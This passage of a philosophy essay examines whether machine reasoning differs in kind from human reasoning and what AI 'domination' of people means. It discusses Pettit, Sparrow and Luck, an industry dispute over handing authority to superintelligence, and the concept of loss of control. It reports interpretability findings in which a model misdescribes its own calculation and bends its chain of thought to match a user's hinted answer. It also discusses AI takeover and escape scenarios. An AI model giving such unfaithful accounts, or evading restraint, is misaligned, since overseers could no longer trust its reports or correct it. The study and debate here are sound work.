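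Perhaps the models simply make occasional slips. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with the disks labelled in random order, so that they couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed as before, but it fell along the curve that an accumulation of small random errors would produce. A little arithmetic shows how abrupt this can look. If a model gets each move wrong with the same small probability, it solves the whole puzzle this often:

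| Disks | Moves | 0.67% chance of error per move | 0.1% chance of error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 36% |

The larger error rate reproduces DeepSeek-R1's results with eight and nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues reject this explanation because R1 still failed when they made it always pick its most probable token, but that token can also be wrong. Their better evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. A steady error rate should not depend on the number of disks, although a single comparison like this could be due to chance.

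*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and still reports limits of this kind. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on their puzzles for comparison. A person who had to dictate 1,023 moves without disks or paper would probably make mistakes too, even with the procedure at hand.

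The model Centaur makes mistakes where people do because Marcel Binz and colleagues trained it to. They further trained an existing language model on Psych-101, a record of more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the theories psychologists had devised for particular experiments.

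Critics answered that predicting people's choices is different from making them in the way people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behavior without cognition, because it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), one has to compare both what a system achieves and how it is built to achieve it, and Centaur's makers assumed functionalism without defending it. Specifically, they would need input-output functionalism, the version that implies Pelczar's workbook has thoughts. An experienced poker player can predict when an opponent will bluff without sharing the nerves that cause the bluff. Centaur's success is therefore weak evidence that people and models reason alike, but it shows that a model can learn the pattern of human error.

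Models also succeed where nearly everyone would fail. Li and colleagues mention a proof that OpenAI published in 2026 about how the equations of fluid flow can break down. They contrast such feats with models' failures at simple variants of a task, such as multiplication, and take this to suggest that models and people reason by fundamentally different mechanisms. Few people who can prove anything so hard have trouble with multiplication. But errors have different consequences in the two kinds of task. Mathematicians can find and repair a faulty step in a proof, while one illegal move ruined a Tower of Hanoi solution. A reasoner with good ideas and a small error rate would do well at proofs and badly at long lists of moves.

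### Can either report its own reasons?

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that 36 and 59 make 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this longer exchange, they found the same features as before, which compute a rough sum and the last digit. They explain that the model learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add through parameter changes that made its answers more accurate, and nothing in this process makes its description match its method.

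A chain of thought can mislead in the same way. In another experiment, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, but the true value is about 0.76 (in radians). The researchers traced the model's computation and found that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get the cosine it needed. When they changed the user's answer, the chain of thought changed to match. With a square root that the model could work out for itself, it calculated properly and the user's answer made no difference.

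People also give false accounts of their reasons. In a classic experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that position had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by drawing on common ideas about why anyone would choose such a thing. Lindsey and colleagues say something similar about the model, which claimed to have carried the 1 much as a shopper might praise the knit of the chosen pair.

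The cases are not quite parallel, though, because the shoppers missed an influence they had no reason to suspect, whereas the model misdescribed its own calculation. Most people who have just added 36 and 59 in their heads can say whether they carried the 1 or added 60 and took 1 away, since they did the steps consciously. So people seem to be better than the model at reporting deliberate steps, but perhaps no better at reporting what influenced them.

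Faulty reasoning is also easier to recognize in people than in models. Li and colleagues scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for logical coherence. Correct human reasoning averaged 1.81 and incorrect reasoning 1.02, a gap of 0.79, but the gap for models was only 0.18. A model that has gone wrong usually still writes orderly paragraphs, so someone who relies on the text may not notice the error. This could be a serious problem for people who supervise machines.

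But a chain of thought is part of the reasoning as well as a report of it. In the school bus example, each line becomes input for the next, so a false line will tend to produce a false answer. Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation and compare it with the model's explanation, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Nisbett and Wilson could infer the real cause of their shoppers' choices only by comparing many shoppers. So a model's behavior may be easier for other people to explain than a person's, even if the model is worse at explaining itself.

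### Degree, organization and radical difference

By definition, everything that computes and communicates has an embodiment factor, so humans and machines differ in it only in degree. If small slips explain the Tower of Hanoi results, those results also show a difference in degree, and cutting the error rate per move tenfold would turn most of the failures with eight disks into successes.

The addition example shows a difference in organization, since the model reaches the same sum by different steps. The results of Li and colleagues also show one, since models used the same elements as people but on different occasions. Such differences may be fairly easy to change. When Li and colleagues instructed models to take their steps in the order typical of successful reasoning, the strongest gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, while weaker models got worse.

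No experiment of this kind could prove a radical difference, meaning one that no threshold explains. An experiment tests a limited number of models, each with limited size and training. If all of them lack some ability, the threshold may lie just beyond the largest. Repeated failure can make a radical difference more probable, as Adler said of his conversation test, but the next model might still succeed. Even if an ability never appeared at any size, the result would apply only to the design tested.

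These experiments also can't detect the difference between people and machines that Boghossian's argument needs. Lindsey and colleagues showed that the features for Texas helped cause the answer "Austin", but not whether the model took the information about Texas to support that answer. That depends on what it is to take one thing to support another, and a more detailed trace would only identify more causes. The question would remain open even if every step in the model matched a step in a person's reasoning.

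## What "dominate" can mean

Even if human and machine reasoning do differ in kind, the argument forbids nothing definite until we know what counts as dominating someone. People use the word for at least five relations between machines and people:

- A machine *outperforms* a person when it reliably does some task better than they can.
- A machine *gives a person orders* when it tells them to do something and they must do it because it told them to, whether or not they see the point.
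- A machine *steers* a person when it changes what they believe or want, and through that what they do.
- A machine *holds unchecked power* over a person when it can interfere in their choices at will and they have no control over whether or how it does so.
- Machines *take control of society* when they, and not people, make the decisions that shape its future.

Any of these can happen without the others. A red light at an empty crossroads orders a driver to stop, but it has no unchecked power, because it only carries out rules that voters can change. A master who never gives his slave orders still holds unchecked power over him. If software alone decided when prisoners could leave their cells, it would hold unchecked power over them even if people still ran the society outside.

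The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives another reason to distinguish these relations. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players agree to this and it helps their careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and uses "disenfranchisement" for cases where AI systems, rather than people, play the key role in deciding how civilization develops.

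### Pettit's definition

The four-step argument takes its sense of the word from Philip Pettit, who means unchecked power. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, starts from the definition that Pettit gave in 1997. One person dominates another to the extent that the first

1. has the capacity to interfere,
2. "on an arbitrary basis",
3. in some of the choices open to the other.

The capacity must be more or less ready for use. A villain who owns a gun but left it at home could come to dominate people in the park, but doesn't yet. Someone who has a gun in their bag without knowing it doesn't dominate anyone either. The last condition allows for degrees, since a boss may have power over what you say about politics but none over whom you marry.

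"Arbitrary" caused confusion because it sounds like "unreasonable". Pettit meant a power that nothing checks except its holder's will, so a boss who makes only sensible decisions can still have an arbitrary power to fire people. By 2012 he preferred "uncontrolled". As Simpson (2017) explains this version in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, you are free in a choice to the extent that nobody has a power to interfere in it that you don't control. You control someone's power if they can use it only on terms you impose.

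One of Pettit's examples shows the difference. You want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make them promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. If you ask for the key tonight and they refuse because of that promise, they are interfering on your terms and don't dominate you. If they refuse out of spite, or because they have decided that drinking is bad for you, they do dominate you, although you go without a drink either way. Similarly, a phone app that locks your games at ten because you set it to is under your control, but one that locks them because it calculates that you need sleep may not be.

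Good intentions therefore don't remove domination. Pettit holds that freedom requires independence even of "the goodwill of others", because a person of goodwill can change their mind. Only an outside check on the power, or something as disabling as a phobia in the person who holds it, removes the domination.

In *Domination and Subordination*, a paper he presented at New York University in September 2026, Pettit (2026) lists four ways to interfere with someone: removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. For example, a company that doesn't want a worker to attend a union meeting can lock the worker in, dock their pay for going, tell them the meeting is off, or threaten to dock their pay. Steering someone by lies or manipulation is therefore interference, but giving them a good argument is not.

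The paper also says that power over someone's choices amounts to domination of the *person* only when it reaches their basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in their society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. People are secure enough in these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power giving them good reason for fear or deference. A person can fail this test without knowing it, because they may find out only years later that somebody had power over them. But the dominator must be an agent and must know about the power. A machine itself, as opposed to the company that owns it, can therefore dominate people only if it can meet those two conditions.

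### Rival accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) sorts theories of domination into four kinds, using two questions. The first is whether we need to know what is right and wrong before we can tell whether someone dominates another. The second is whether domination always works through rules or claims to authority that some people accept as legitimate.

| Does it depend on right and wrong? | Does it depend on accepted authority? | What the victim is vulnerable to | Among its defenders |
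|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Interference or coercion | Pettit, Frank Lovett |
| Yes | No | Moral wrongs, or harm to their interests | Ian Shapiro, Eva Kittay |
| No | Yes | Power that society treats as legitimate | Michael Thompson, Christopher Lebron |
| Yes | Yes | Such power, when it denies them an equal say in the rules | Rainer Forst, Henry Richardson |

Theories of domination disagree about whether a machine that seizes power by force and then treats everybody well dominates people. It does on Pettit's account but not on Kittay's, because Kittay thinks unequal power, like that of a nurse over a helpless patient, becomes domination only through abuse. Several theorists who think domination requires accepted authority hold that a mob boss who demands protection money doesn't dominate the shopkeeper, since he wants only the money and doesn't claim a right to it. By that reasoning, the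 machine would not dominate anyone until people began to accept its rule, which is an odd result for anyone who hopes to prevent a takeover.

Kittay's worry about nurses is a serious one for Pettit. Parents can harm their children, and a strong, gentle man can overpower most of the people he meets, so his account seems to imply that domination is everywhere. Defenders answer that what matters is what someone can do without being punished. Laws against abuse reduce a nurse's domination of a patient because they make hurting the patient risky, even though it remains possible. This answer works for nurses because courts and police are stronger than they are, so it would not work for a machine that nobody could punish.

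Simpson goes further and argues that if goodwill doesn't count, nobody is free. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. They have no plan to combine, but the slave can still do what he wants only because they let him, so on this view he is not free. Everyone else is in the same position, because everyone has neighbors who could gang up on them. Pettit replies that the power to dominate must belong to an actual agent or group that knows it has that power. Hostile customers in a café dominate you if each knows that the others would join in against you, but strangers who merely might come to agree do not. Copies of one AI model might meet this condition more easily than neighbors do, since each copy might be able to predict what the others would do.

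In his early work, Lovett thought that known and strictly enforced rules were enough to prevent domination, whoever wrote them. Suppose a delivery company's software dismisses any driver whose rating falls below 4.6, and every driver knows this. On Pettit's view, the company dominates its drivers through that rule if they have no say in it, but on Lovett's early view it doesn't. Lovett accepted that apartheid might have stopped being domination, while remaining oppressive, if officials had applied its laws strictly enough. That seems a serious drawback of the early view. His more recent view counts any public limit on someone's power as reducing domination, but doesn't claim that rules alone remove it.

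Gädeke thinks that Pettit's definition is too broad in another way. In her view, someone dominates you only if laws or social norms give them their power, as they once gave husbands power over their wives. A mugger who happens to catch you alone in the park doesn't dominate you, because his power comes only from the opportunity. Similarly, a program that broke into your computer and demanded money would not dominate you, but one that a government had put in charge of your benefits could.

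The philosopher Niko Kolodny rejects domination as the main complaint. He thinks we object instead to ranking below another person, and that only individual human beings can stand in that relation. If he is right, nobody can be inferior to a machine in this sense, and the wrong of machine rule would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in our inferiority to the people behind the machine.

Pettit's account suits the four-step argument best, because the argument is meant to forbid domination even by a machine that behaves well. A defender of the argument therefore has a reason to prefer his account, but the fit is no evidence that the account is true.

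### Six cases

The five relations are easiest to tell apart through examples of particular machines. In the last example below, a superintelligence could overrule anyone but has so far let people run their own affairs.

| | Outperforms people? | Gives orders? | Steers? | Unchecked power? | Controls society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Navigation app | Yes, at finding routes | Only in form | Yes | Very little | No |
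| Autopilot | Often | No | No | Not while the pilot can switch it off | No |
| Software that assigns and dismisses drivers | Perhaps | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, if drivers can't contest its decisions | No |
| Persuasive chatbot | Perhaps | No | Yes | Some, if it can deceive at will | Not by itself |
| Benevolent superintelligence | Yes | Not yet | Not yet | Yes | Not yet |

A driver can ignore a navigation app's instruction to turn left, and the app will work out a new route. The app could mislead a driver who doesn't know the city, but the driver can still read road signs, and a longer trip rarely threatens anyone's basic liberties. An autopilot flies the plane on terms the pilot sets, much as a friend might keep the key to your drinks cabinet on terms you set. It would be different if the autopilot could stop the pilot from landing.

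Drivers are in a worse position. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes workplaces where algorithms hand out work, cut the paid hours of people who miss targets the algorithms set, and even dismiss them, usually with no way to contest the decision. A driver who could easily find an equally good job would depend much less on the software. But the power may belong to people rather than to the software. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that those who develop and deploy AI systems dominate the people those systems affect, partly because nobody can see how the systems reach their decisions and so nobody has to answer for them.

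The chatbot is harder to judge. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea of liberty to algorithms that influence how people act and think. A chatbot that changes your mind about a vaccine by showing you good studies leaves you as free as a good teacher would. One that hides contrary studies misrepresents your options, which is interference. The two may feel the same to you. A chatbot that shaped the opinions of millions might also influence elections without making any political decisions. Bales thinks such cases raise many of the same questions as disenfranchisement.

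People might live happily beside the benevolent superintelligence for centuries and never notice its power. Pettit would still say that it dominates them, because it could block any of their choices, like a doorkeeper who could shut an open door. If nobody has built such a machine, nobody is yet under its power, although people have reason to worry in proportion to how likely it is to be built.

If "dominate" means outperform, the rule that machines must not dominate people is plainly false, since it would forbid pocket calculators. If it means give any orders, the rule is also false, because installing a traffic light doesn't wrong drivers. If it means steer people in any way, the rule would prevent a program from correcting a patient's mistaken belief about a dose, though a ban on steering by deception is plausible. The rule is most plausible if "dominate" means hold unchecked power or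 control society, but even then some people think a machine with good enough judgment should have authority.

The European Commission's expert group on AI mixed these senses when it wrote in its 2019 ethics guidelines that AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". Most of those verbs are about steering people, and most describe actions. A superintelligence that never used its power might break none of these rules except, arguably, the one against subordinating people. The word "unjustifiably" also allows subordination that somebody can justify, so the guidelines are weaker than the prohibition in the four-step argument.

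### The dispute of November 2026

The same confusion appeared in a public dispute among the heads of AI companies. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with discussions there said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

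Rivals had already spoken up without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not be okay with "a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* also quotes him as saying that month that a cure for cancer in exchange for all future agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

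Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for such decisions. He said this argument applied "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished government by AI from AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating tasks could save many lives, but he wanted limits where it would eliminate many jobs too quickly, or where AI would build its own successors without meaningful human supervision.

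Amodei's earlier remarks, which Mills quoted, show that the two sides were arguing about different things. In February he had said that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical" cases, which is about letting a machine do a task when it outperforms people. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and would be "ordering humans" around, which is about who gives orders. An essay from the same year described one possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. That is much closer to control of society, although Amodei added that the standards could derive from human values. The Straits Times noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

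His distinction is good, but it leaves a gap. Assigning shifts and dismissing drivers are particular tasks that a company can automate without handing over the government, but unlike driving a car or designing a drug, they involve deciding what other people may do. A society could keep all its elections and still put most of its workers, patients and tenants under the unchecked power of software, or of whoever runs the software. Neither Wang's objection to a "handover of society" nor Amodei's objection to government by AI clearly covers this.

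"Free will" was also the wrong phrase. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, distinguishes social freedom from free will in the philosophers' sense. A slave can deliberate and choose as well as anyone and has as much free will as his master, but he lacks protection from the master.

Altman and Amodei may disagree less than they sounded. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", which is close to what Amodei said of government by AI. Axios stood by its report, which was partly about Anthropic's staff, and Amodei spoke only for himself in denying it.

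### Losing control of AI and losing control to it

Both sides talked about "control". In AI safety research, loss of control usually means that people can no longer restrain an AI system, while in public debate it often means that AI rules people. One can happen without the other. For example, a program might escape its owner's restraints but have no power over anyone, perhaps because it can't reach anything that matters.

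Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals, whose outcome isn't already certain, and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a fine harvest who can't cook still goes hungry, so power over things is not enough. On their account, control has four parts, each of which can fail. Take a town that wants clean water:

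1. The town must be able to set goals and change them. It fails if the council can never agree on what to do.
2. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It fails if a broken sensor reports that dirty water is clean.
3. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. It fails if a flood is too much for the pumps.
4. The goals of everyone involved must fit together. It fails if a contractor earns more by pumping more water, however dirty.

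AI can cause any of these failures without gaining control. Suppose the town lets software run its waterworks, the engineers retire, and one day the software stops. The town has lost control of its water, but nobody has gained it and nobody dominates the town. In Pettit's terms, this is more like a drought than like having a master. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a similar loss on a larger scale, in which people within twenty years no longer understand the systems that run finance, politics and science.

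Domination can also occur where people seem to keep control in Chin and colleagues' sense. People under the benevolent superintelligence might have clean water every day, set their own goals and nearly always achieve them, but only for as long as the machine allows it. Whether they achieve their goals "reliably" is debatable. If reliability had to hold even when the machine's goals changed, Chin and colleagues' definition could exclude such cases from counting as control, which would bring it close to Pettit's.

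Successfully restraining AI would not end domination either. An AI that always obeys its owner is completely controlled, yet the owner can use it to dominate everyone else.

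## Whether a machine, even a well-meaning one, can dominate people

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on what might happen once computers got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence want to build a "friendly" AI that would still care about people after they could no longer restrain it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would not solve the problem, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

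### Kind owners

Sparrow relies on Pettit's definition of domination, by which an unused power to interfere at will already takes away freedom. His argument is short:

1. People are free only if nobody could interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence could do so, however friendly it was.
3. So nobody who lived under a friendly superintelligence would be free.

He infers that if AI research really might lead to a superintelligence, a concern for freedom gives people strong reason to stop it. He admits that he can't tell how likely that is.

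Most of the paper defends the second premise. Sparrow argues that a friendly machine could dominate us even if it interfered only for our good, because a dictator who acts only in people's interests is still a dictator. Power used in people's interests leaves them free only if they could resist it when they disagreed.

The machine could also ask first, letting people choose the goals and then working out how to reach them, more like a civil service than a parliament. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, since people can already use AI as a tool in that way. But he holds that power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to give citizens reasons they accept, and if it fails, they must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, even if it were willing to listen to their arguments.

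Engineers might instead build the friendliness in so deeply that the machine never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that it could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would depend on what it wanted. They would be free only if the machine *couldn't* act against their interests, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. He doubts that anybody could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he wonders whether a machine with that limit would count as an agent. He also warns that a machine with a fixed idea of our interests would go on serving that idea even after our interests had changed.

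Pettit, too, needs the fine distinction between never wanting something and being unable to want it, because on his account a phobia can remove domination but goodwill can't. A man terrified of knives can't stab you even if he would like to, whereas a kind man with a knife has no wish to. The friendliness that engineers now train into language models looks more like kindness, because anyone able to retrain the model, perhaps including the model itself, could reverse it.

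Sparrow also applies what Pettit calls the eyeball test, whether people can look one another in the eye. A superintelligence probably wouldn't have eyes, and looking into its security cameras wouldn't reassure anyone. People would have good reason to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed, and would find it hard to make plans without knowing how it might react. The test adds little to the argument, because this fear and flattery follow from the power that the second premise already asserts. But it gives some idea of what life under a superintelligence would be like even if nothing bad ever happened.

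He allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, provided they recognize the prospect as a threat and not a promise. The four-step argument has no such exception.

### The same argument about God

The philosopher Morgan Luck replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that, by the same reasoning, we should hope God does not exist. He agrees that a lot depends on the question, and compares it to boarding a plane. Most people fly because they expect to arrive safely and know that crashes are rare. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everybody survived after a few traumatic days, nobody would need to ask about the odds. If Sparrow is right, the best case for superintelligence is like that hijacking.

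Luck uses "God" to mean any being at least as powerful, knowing and good as a friendly superintelligence would be. He has in mind the God of the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore good. Such a God could interfere in anybody's choices. So anyone who wants there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, must either reject one of the premises or find a relevant difference between God and the machine. Luck looks for a difference in each of Sparrow's answers.

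For Pettit, even a good God would dominate us. God would act on God's own view of what is good for us, which Pettit counts as paternalism and therefore as domination, even if the view is correct. Asking us first what we wanted would not help, because we still could not remove God from power or look God in the eye as equals.

The remaining doubt is whether a machine that cannot have certain desires would be an agent. A perfectly good God can't want anything wicked, yet believers don't think this makes God any less of an agent. You are an agent too, even though you probably couldn't bring yourself to want to torture a child for fun.

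Luck does not draw out one consequence of this last comparison. If an agent can be unable to want certain things, a superintelligence might meet Sparrow's condition for human freedom, and so might God. But an inability to want evil rules out only malicious interference. A perfectly good being could overrule people for their own good, so on Pettit's account it would still dominate them, and the comparison with God would still hold.

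A better objection to the argument is that wishing for something differs from building it. Unlike God, a superintelligence would exist only if someone decided to build it, and that person would put everyone else under its power, mostly without asking them. A person can consistently hope for a good God and object to that decision. Luck also cites a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he describes. But Pettit may have meant a republic whose own citizens had such minds, not one in which machines ruled people.

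Luck himself would give up the assumption that people should want to be completely free. He imagines two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent, and decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its comforts. In one future, the machine can't act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates sentient life everywhere. In the other, the machine can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although the machine dominates us in it. He concludes that people should want to be *optimally* free, or as free as they can be while someone can still stop them when that is right.

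Luck draws support from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, though they should dominate as little as they can. Removing all of that power, she argues, would deprive children of care and intimacy, which they need more than freedom from domination. Luck concludes from this only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, but he hopes he would not begrudge its existence if it were.

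The story of the two futures proves less than it seems to. For Pettit, only power over basic liberties makes someone a master, and basic liberties must be choices that everyone can exercise at once. Wiping out other civilizations is not such a choice, so a machine that could prevent only that would resemble a law against murder. The machine in the story is a master because it could also stop people from marrying or moving house, and the story gives no reason to want it to have that power. Luck could answer that any machine able to stop a galactic war would be able to do these things too.

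Nobody seems to have replied to him directly, but Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, comes close to restating the case against even a perfectly benevolent ruler. Rost tests a superintelligence with limited official powers against six requirements for legitimate institutions, and it fails four. Better design might repair two of the failures, for example by setting firmer limits on the machine's powers, but it can't repair the other two, one of which is domination. People can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary. Members of a legislature can more or less do this with a central bank. If a superintelligence ordered a town to move because of a flood that no human scientist could foresee, the townspeople could appeal, but neither they nor anyone hearing the appeal could judge whether the order was sound.

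This explains better than the comparison with pets why benevolence isn't enough. But it would apply equally to a being that reasoned the same way people do, only far better, so the explanation requires only a difference in degree.

### Whether unused power is enough

The argument about pets fails if unused power does not reduce freedom. Matthew Kramer, one of Pettit's critics, imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbors but lives alone, foraging for food and meditating. According to Simpson, Kramer concludes that the giant dominates his neighbors without making them any less free. That seems right about their daily lives, which have not changed. But a republican will ask what happens when the neighbors want to build on the land where he forages.

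Simpson has a more radical objection, which the case of the slave with three kind masters was meant to prepare. It concerns a people and its government:

1. A government that nobody could resist would dominate its citizens.
2. So citizens must be able to resist it, in the last resort by revolution.
3. No citizen can make a revolution alone. They have this power only together.
4. People who could overthrow a government together could also attack any one person together.
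5. So either the government dominates each citizen, or the other citizens do.

If this is right, nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense, so the fact that people would lack this freedom under a superintelligence is not an objection specific to superintelligence.

Pettit might reply that people who have not yet joined forces have no joint power. Simpson responds with the example of a swimmer in trouble. If the people on a beach could form a human chain and pull him out, they already have the power to save him before anyone links arms. If they lacked that power until they linked arms, then by the same reasoning, citizens who haven't yet risen against their government would have no power to resist it.

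Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that self-restraint isn't a sufficient check and that citizens who have not yet organized can have real power, but they deny that every possible group has it. In their example, a woman jogs through a park each evening, and any two people who live nearby could attack her together, though none could do so alone. Even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it unless each knew what the other wanted and both knew of some plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, neither can safely find out what the other wants, because asking the wrong person would bring disgrace or the police.

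This also answers the argument about revolution. Citizens of a working democracy can expect support if they protest against a coup, whereas someone who called on them to attack a random neighbor could expect condemnation. Lovett and Pettit add that the habits and organizations that make the protest possible also make the attack harder.

Their answer is convincing for the jogger but less so for people whom many of their neighbors already despise. Lovett and Pettit grant this for Pettit's hostile café customers, who know that they would support one another. In Simpson's harder case, a young Dalit, a member of the caste once called untouchable, draws water from the village well in a place where everybody has sincerely given up caste. The villagers' beliefs protect him. A villager who relapsed would find no allies, which is a real check, but it consists of the other villagers' goodwill. It seems,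 as Simpson concludes, that nobody can be free without relying to some extent on other people's decency.

This reasoning does little to show that a superintelligence would not dominate people. The jogger is safe because her attackers would have to work together. A machine that could overpower everyone by itself would need no allies, so it could use its power as readily as a slave-owner. Pettit can therefore drop the claim that every conceivable threat dominates people and still hold that this machine would.

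### Whether a dominator needs a will

So far the machine has had wishes of its own. Pettit thinks domination requires this, because domination means being subject to another's will, and only an agent has a will. His standard for agency is fairly low. An agent is a system that can reliably achieve some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Some agents make plans for whatever comes up, like a town council that tries to keep the public safe. Others only choose among ready-made plans, like a team of lifeguards with one drill for a swimmer with cramp and another for a swimmer carried out by the current. Even the lifeguards could dominate people at the beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

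An AI agent that tries to book a flight, finds it full and looks for another seems to meet this standard. But the dominator must also know that it has the power to interfere. A chatbot that could swing an election but had no representation of that fact would not dominate the voters, though it might harm them greatly.

Simpler software has no will at all, and some philosophers welcome this. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that replacing officials with automated systems can make people freer. Suppose the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Because the phrase is vague, courts will often defer to the officer, so whether you are searched depends on one person's judgment, even if that judgment is fair. A red-light camera has no moods, and drivers don't have to be polite to it. Simpson makes a similar suggestion in passing. He argues that people can only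 ever be protected by other people's choices, but adds that machines might one day protect them without choosing to.

Sparks and Jayaram exclude highly advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will. Once we take that exception seriously, the four-step argument faces a dilemma:

- If a machine has no will, it can't dominate anyone, so the rule that machines must not dominate people has nothing to forbid.
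- If a machine has a will, it pursues goals, keeps track of its surroundings, knows what it could do to people, and can do it or refrain. That looks a lot like a reasoner, so it becomes harder to maintain that its reasoning differs in kind from ours.

The dilemma is serious, but a machine might fall between its two sides. Pettit once described such a case, a robot that has beliefs but can't ask whether they are consistent and so, he thought, can't reason. If it pursued its goals reliably and knew which doors it could lock, it would meet his present standard for an agent. So a machine might dominate people without taking one thing to support another in the sense that Boghossian requires. A machine with a will might also lack a body, needs and a childhood. If those things affect how a person reasons, a defender who relies on Dreyfus or Weizenbaum can accept the second side of the dilemma without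 much difficulty.

How far this helps depends on whether such a robot would be a master or only a hazard. A bear in the next valley can interfere with your walks, in a loose sense when it pleases, but nobody would call it your master, because you can't ask it for permission. On Pettit's account of domination, the dominated person acts, in effect, with the other's permission. A robot that hears requests, remembers who made them and grants or refuses them seems closer to a master than to a bear, even if it never reflects on its beliefs.

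However, the claim that machines reason differently from people is harder to defend for the machine that people fear most, a superintelligence that could outwit all of humanity. To do that, it would have to notice its own mistakes, anticipate objections and revise its plans. A defender could still say that it did so without really reasoning, but then the claimed difference would not affect anything the machine could do, and it would be harder to see why people should care about it.

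### The people behind the machine

A defender could avoid the dilemma by saying that the dominator is whoever controls the machine, not the machine itself. *Digital Domination* makes this argument about social media and online advertising. Facebook helped with research showing that people post more cheerful things when the company shows them more cheerful posts, and gloomier things when it shows them gloomier posts. Elon Musk, who owns X, agreed to Turkish leaders' demand that he hide some posts in Turkey before an important election. When Victor Miller tried to run a chatbot for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access to stop the campaign. Most people would probably approve of OpenAI's decision, but the voters had no say in it.

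*Digital Domination* argues that being able to delete an account gives people little protection. Avoiding companies such as Google almost entirely would mean giving up a large part of the internet, including the parts most jobs require. And someone who leaves still lives under politicians elected by people who stayed.

Some of its examples are weaker. A man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that ring advertisements won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behavior because of what an algorithm might do, but the threat barely affects his basic liberties, and the private window prevents it. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, gives a stronger reason to call AI systems dominating. People increasingly depend on these systems, including ones that look harmless, for the liberties they need to take part in society.

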